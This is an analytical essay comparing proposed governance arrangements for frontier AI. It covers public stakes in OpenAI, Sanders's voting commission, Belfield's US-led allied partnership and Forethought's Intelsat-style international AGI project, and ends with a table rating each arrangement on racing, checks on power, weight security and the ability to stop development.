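President Trump has not said how his proposed partnership with the public would work. On 10 June he said he would soon meet 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss it, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Vice-President JD Vance said Trump supported giving the public a stake and preferred "pre-distribution" to cash payments. Within the cabinet, Lutnick wanted a sovereign wealth fund, while Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts,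 a type of investment account for children, according to Fortune (2026).

All of these plans were still proposals in late July. In June, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for taking the stakes, although the government already held shares in Intel and IBM. Sanders had no official cosponsors when he introduced his bill. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reported that more than a year of talks had produced no terms. On 22 July, Kalash still described the stake as something OpenAI had reportedly discussed.

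Critics disagree about who would be taking advantage of whom. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. Techdirt describes Trump as demanding a cut in return for leaving them alone. Both could be right, since a company would be paying for protection whether it offered to pay or Trump demanded it.

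The main objection to any stake is that a government may go easy on a company it partly owns. Besides keeping the fund separate and largely without votes, Kalash wants rules against special treatment: open tenders for government contracts, full liability for harm, and no automatic rescue if the company fails. The no-rescue rule would be hard to keep. If the shares collapsed, millions of voters would lose a dividend they had come to expect, and they would press the government to prop the companies up. They would do so even though the fund would have paid nothing for its shares and, according to Sanders's office, companies would bear any losses.

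Kalash's safeguards work by removing the government's control over the companies, so a passive fund might be fair to taxpayers and still do nothing about racing, secrecy or the ability to stop development. Sanders's commission could do more because it would hold half the votes in every large American developer. It could press all of them to slow down together, and it would have no reason to care which of them won. But it would earn less if they slowed down, and it would look to Beijing like a government body with a veto over the whole industry.

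### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield proposes that the United States develop frontier AI with its allies and with private companies. The closest precedent in Belfield's view is the F-35 fighter, for which Lockheed Martin was the main contractor and several allied countries shared the cost. The F-35 also became notorious for delays and overspending. The AI partnership would grow in five phases:

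1. Governments agree on a pilot project, choose private partners and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. The partnership builds a cluster, trains one frontier model on it, and gives members access. It tests the model before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members pay for a larger cluster, and decide every year or two whether to continue.
4. The remaining private and national projects join. The partnership would not ban outside training, but it would get the best chips first and might eventually get all of them.
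5. The partnership makes agreements with adversaries and becomes the main site for inspections.

The United States would make the final decisions about training and release. Allies would have a right to be informed and consulted, and they could leave, but they would probably have no vote. The cluster would be on American soil, and American security agencies would protect it.

Belfield gives several reasons why a joint project should alarm China less than an American one would. A president planning a surprise attack would have to hide it from allies and companies or persuade them to join in. Members would also need to share the planned start date and compute use of each training run, along with the test results, and they could pass an edited version of this information to Beijing. Because the project would grow through large, public investments, a member would be unlikely to be hiding another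 project of the same size.

The second reason is the most convincing, since the documents would exist anyway. The third is weaker, because a secret project could start from a copy of the partnership's own model and so might not need to be as large. The timing is also a problem, because inspections come in the last phase, after the partnership has absorbed its competitors and gained priority access to the chips that China wants. China would have most reason to worry during the years before inspectors arrived. The partnership could reduce this danger by sharing test results with Beijing from the pilot onwards.

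Allies also have reason to hesitate, because the United States might shut them out once the project succeeded, as it did Britain and Canada after the Manhattan Project. Belfield replies that allies have more leverage now. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that an American project would need, and they could instead supply a rival project with European backing. But the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China, so Belfield considers this threat only partly credible. The threat would also weaken once the partnership had enough chips.

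Belfield ranks the partnership above both private and national projects on five of seven qualities, including peacefulness and resistance to misuse. The partnership comes second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. Belfield concedes that moving from about four leading projects to one would concentrate power further, and wants oversight by Congress and the courts.

### How Intelsat gave allies a vote

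Allies had a formal vote in Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States led in this technology in the early 1960s and could have built a network alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US government chose to share one mainly for political reasons. It wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and it expected the telephone company AT&T to serve mostly rich countries.

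In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to set up a satellite communications network with other countries. Communications companies held half of Comsat's shares and the public held the rest. The president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the satellites. Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

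Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use of the network. The United States began with 60.1 per cent and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States also needed some European support. After 60 days without agreement, 8.5 per cent was enough for decisions on matters such as budgets and launches, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely.

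Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, and by 1969 its satellites covered every inhabited continent. The allies had accepted American dominance partly because the first agreement was temporary. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and phased out Comsat's management over the next few years. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AGI

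In January 2026 Forethought set out how a similar organisation could develop AGI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip industry. China could join later, and Taiwan would not be a founder, to make that more likely.

The organisation would hire one or more existing developers and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train models above 10<sup>27</sup> operations outside the project without its permission, and not to give their models the ability to automate much of AI research. Countries outside the project that accepted the limit would get access to its models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate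 their sovereignty. Countries that did not accept it would lose all AI-related trade with members.

| Holder | Share of equity | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries that accept the limits | 10% | Apparently only if they join |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

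The second condition, that six of the nine founders must agree, would at first be the allies' only real check on the United States. Some of the equity carries no vote, so the American share of the votes would be higher than 52 per cent. If only the founders voted, it would be 52 out of 67, or 78 per cent. The United States would keep its two-thirds majority until other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the six-founder rule, so the United States could at first deploy a superintelligent system over the objections of every other member.

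The proposal also contains physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, who could reassemble them only if two-thirds agreed. Forethought is unsure whether the encryption is technically possible. A data centre needs usable weights to run a model, so the United States might be able to seize a working copy along with the building.

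A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the Effective Altruism Forum raised the opposite worry, that a project with many member countries could hardly stop the technology from spreading. Forethought suggests giving full technical access only to a few founders. This would help, but spies would still have more targets with nine governments than with one.

The history of Intelsat is also less encouraging about rivals than about allies. The Soviet Union had little reason to compete, because it was behind in the technology and most of its long-distance communications were domestic. It did not launch a competing system until 1971, and that system stayed small. China, by contrast, has strong developers and strong reasons to continue. The promise of profits and sovereignty is meant to change that, but China would have to trust the promise even after the project had become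 powerful enough to break it.

A temporary agreement may also be worth less to allies for AI than it was for satellites. European governments could wait for a better satellite deal because their bargaining position would improve as their own technology caught up. If the first AGI gives its owner a lasting advantage, they might have nothing to bargain with when talks reopened. Forethought's draft allows up to five years after AGI to reach a permanent agreement.

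Forethought tentatively calls the proposal the most desirable feasible one, but expects many of its details to be wrong. It worries mainly that the arrangement would be unusual, that bureaucracy would lead to bad decisions, and that power might become more concentrated than under well-regulated private development. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of the work as unfinished, with no plans to continue it.

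### The arrangements compared

Nobody has tried any of these designs on frontier AI, so the entries in the table below are judgements. The table separates passive from voting stakes because they have very different effects.

| Arrangement | Number of racers | Legibility to rivals | Checks on power | Security of weights | Ability to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly regulated competition | Many: only cost keeps companies out | Medium: products are public, but nobody clearly speaks for the country | Medium: competitors and customers, but few public controls | Weak: many companies, each paying for its own protection | Weak: a company that stops alone loses ground |
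| Utility rules and a public option | Many: the rules protect new entrants | Medium: the rules are public, but government models may be secret | Strong: competitors survive and officials gain expertise | Weak: many holders, and no security standard in the plan | Weak: the rules do not cover pace |
| Passive public stake | Unchanged: the fund cannot direct anyone | Unchanged: shares reveal little about models | Slightly weaker: the state profits from the companies it regulates | Unchanged: companies keep the weights | Unchanged: the fund has no say |
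| Half the votes in every developer | Many, but with one common shareholder | Medium: a named commission, with unclear independence | Mixed: a check on executives, but one body with influence everywhere | Unchanged, unless the commission demands better protection | Medium: it can block risky plans but needs allies to impose a halt |
| Allied partnership | One in the West by phase four, plus China | Medium, then high if inspections begin | Medium: allies can object and leave, but cannot outvote Washington | Strong: one site under state protection | Strong: one government can order it |
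| Intelsat for AGI | One among members, plus China if it stays out | Fairly high: a public treaty and shared records | Fairly strong if six founders must agree, weak under the draft treaty | Uncertain: strong encryption, but sites in several countries | Strong: an American majority or the founders' switches |
| National project | One, plus China | Low: clear who decides, unclear what exists and why | Weak: no competitor or partner at home or abroad | Strong against criminals, uncertain against China | Easy to order, but the project exists to win |

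The joint projects make it easier to stop frontier development because they put all of it under one management. This also worries their critics, since a government that can halt all frontier development can also keep it for itself. Both designs rely on allied governments to replace the competitors that a merger removes. Allied governments are stronger than companies, but there are fewer of them, they depend more on the United States, and they may prefer a share of the advantage to a fight over how Washington uses it.

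Utility rules keep power divided but do not slow the race. A government could partly address this by limiting the pace of development, setting a security standard and regularly inspecting large data centres. The result would still depend on China accepting a similar limit, but inspectors would at least be visiting commercial sites rather than military ones.

Some arrangements are also easier to undo than others. Congress can repeal a utility rule, and a passive fund can sell its shares. Recreating several independent developers after a country has merged them would be much harder, because the staff, chips and weights would be in one place. Belfield's partnership keeps the option of independent developers open until the fourth phase, which is a good reason to separate the pilot from any promise to absorb the rest of the industry.

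Governments could also postpone the choice. Under another proposal in Forethought's series, the United States would pause frontier development for a month once AI crossed agreed thresholds, and call other countries together to draft treaties. Intelsat's founders took two years to reach a temporary agreement about satellites, even though the United States was in a hurry and had invited only a small group. A month would be enough only if governments had settled most of the terms beforehand.
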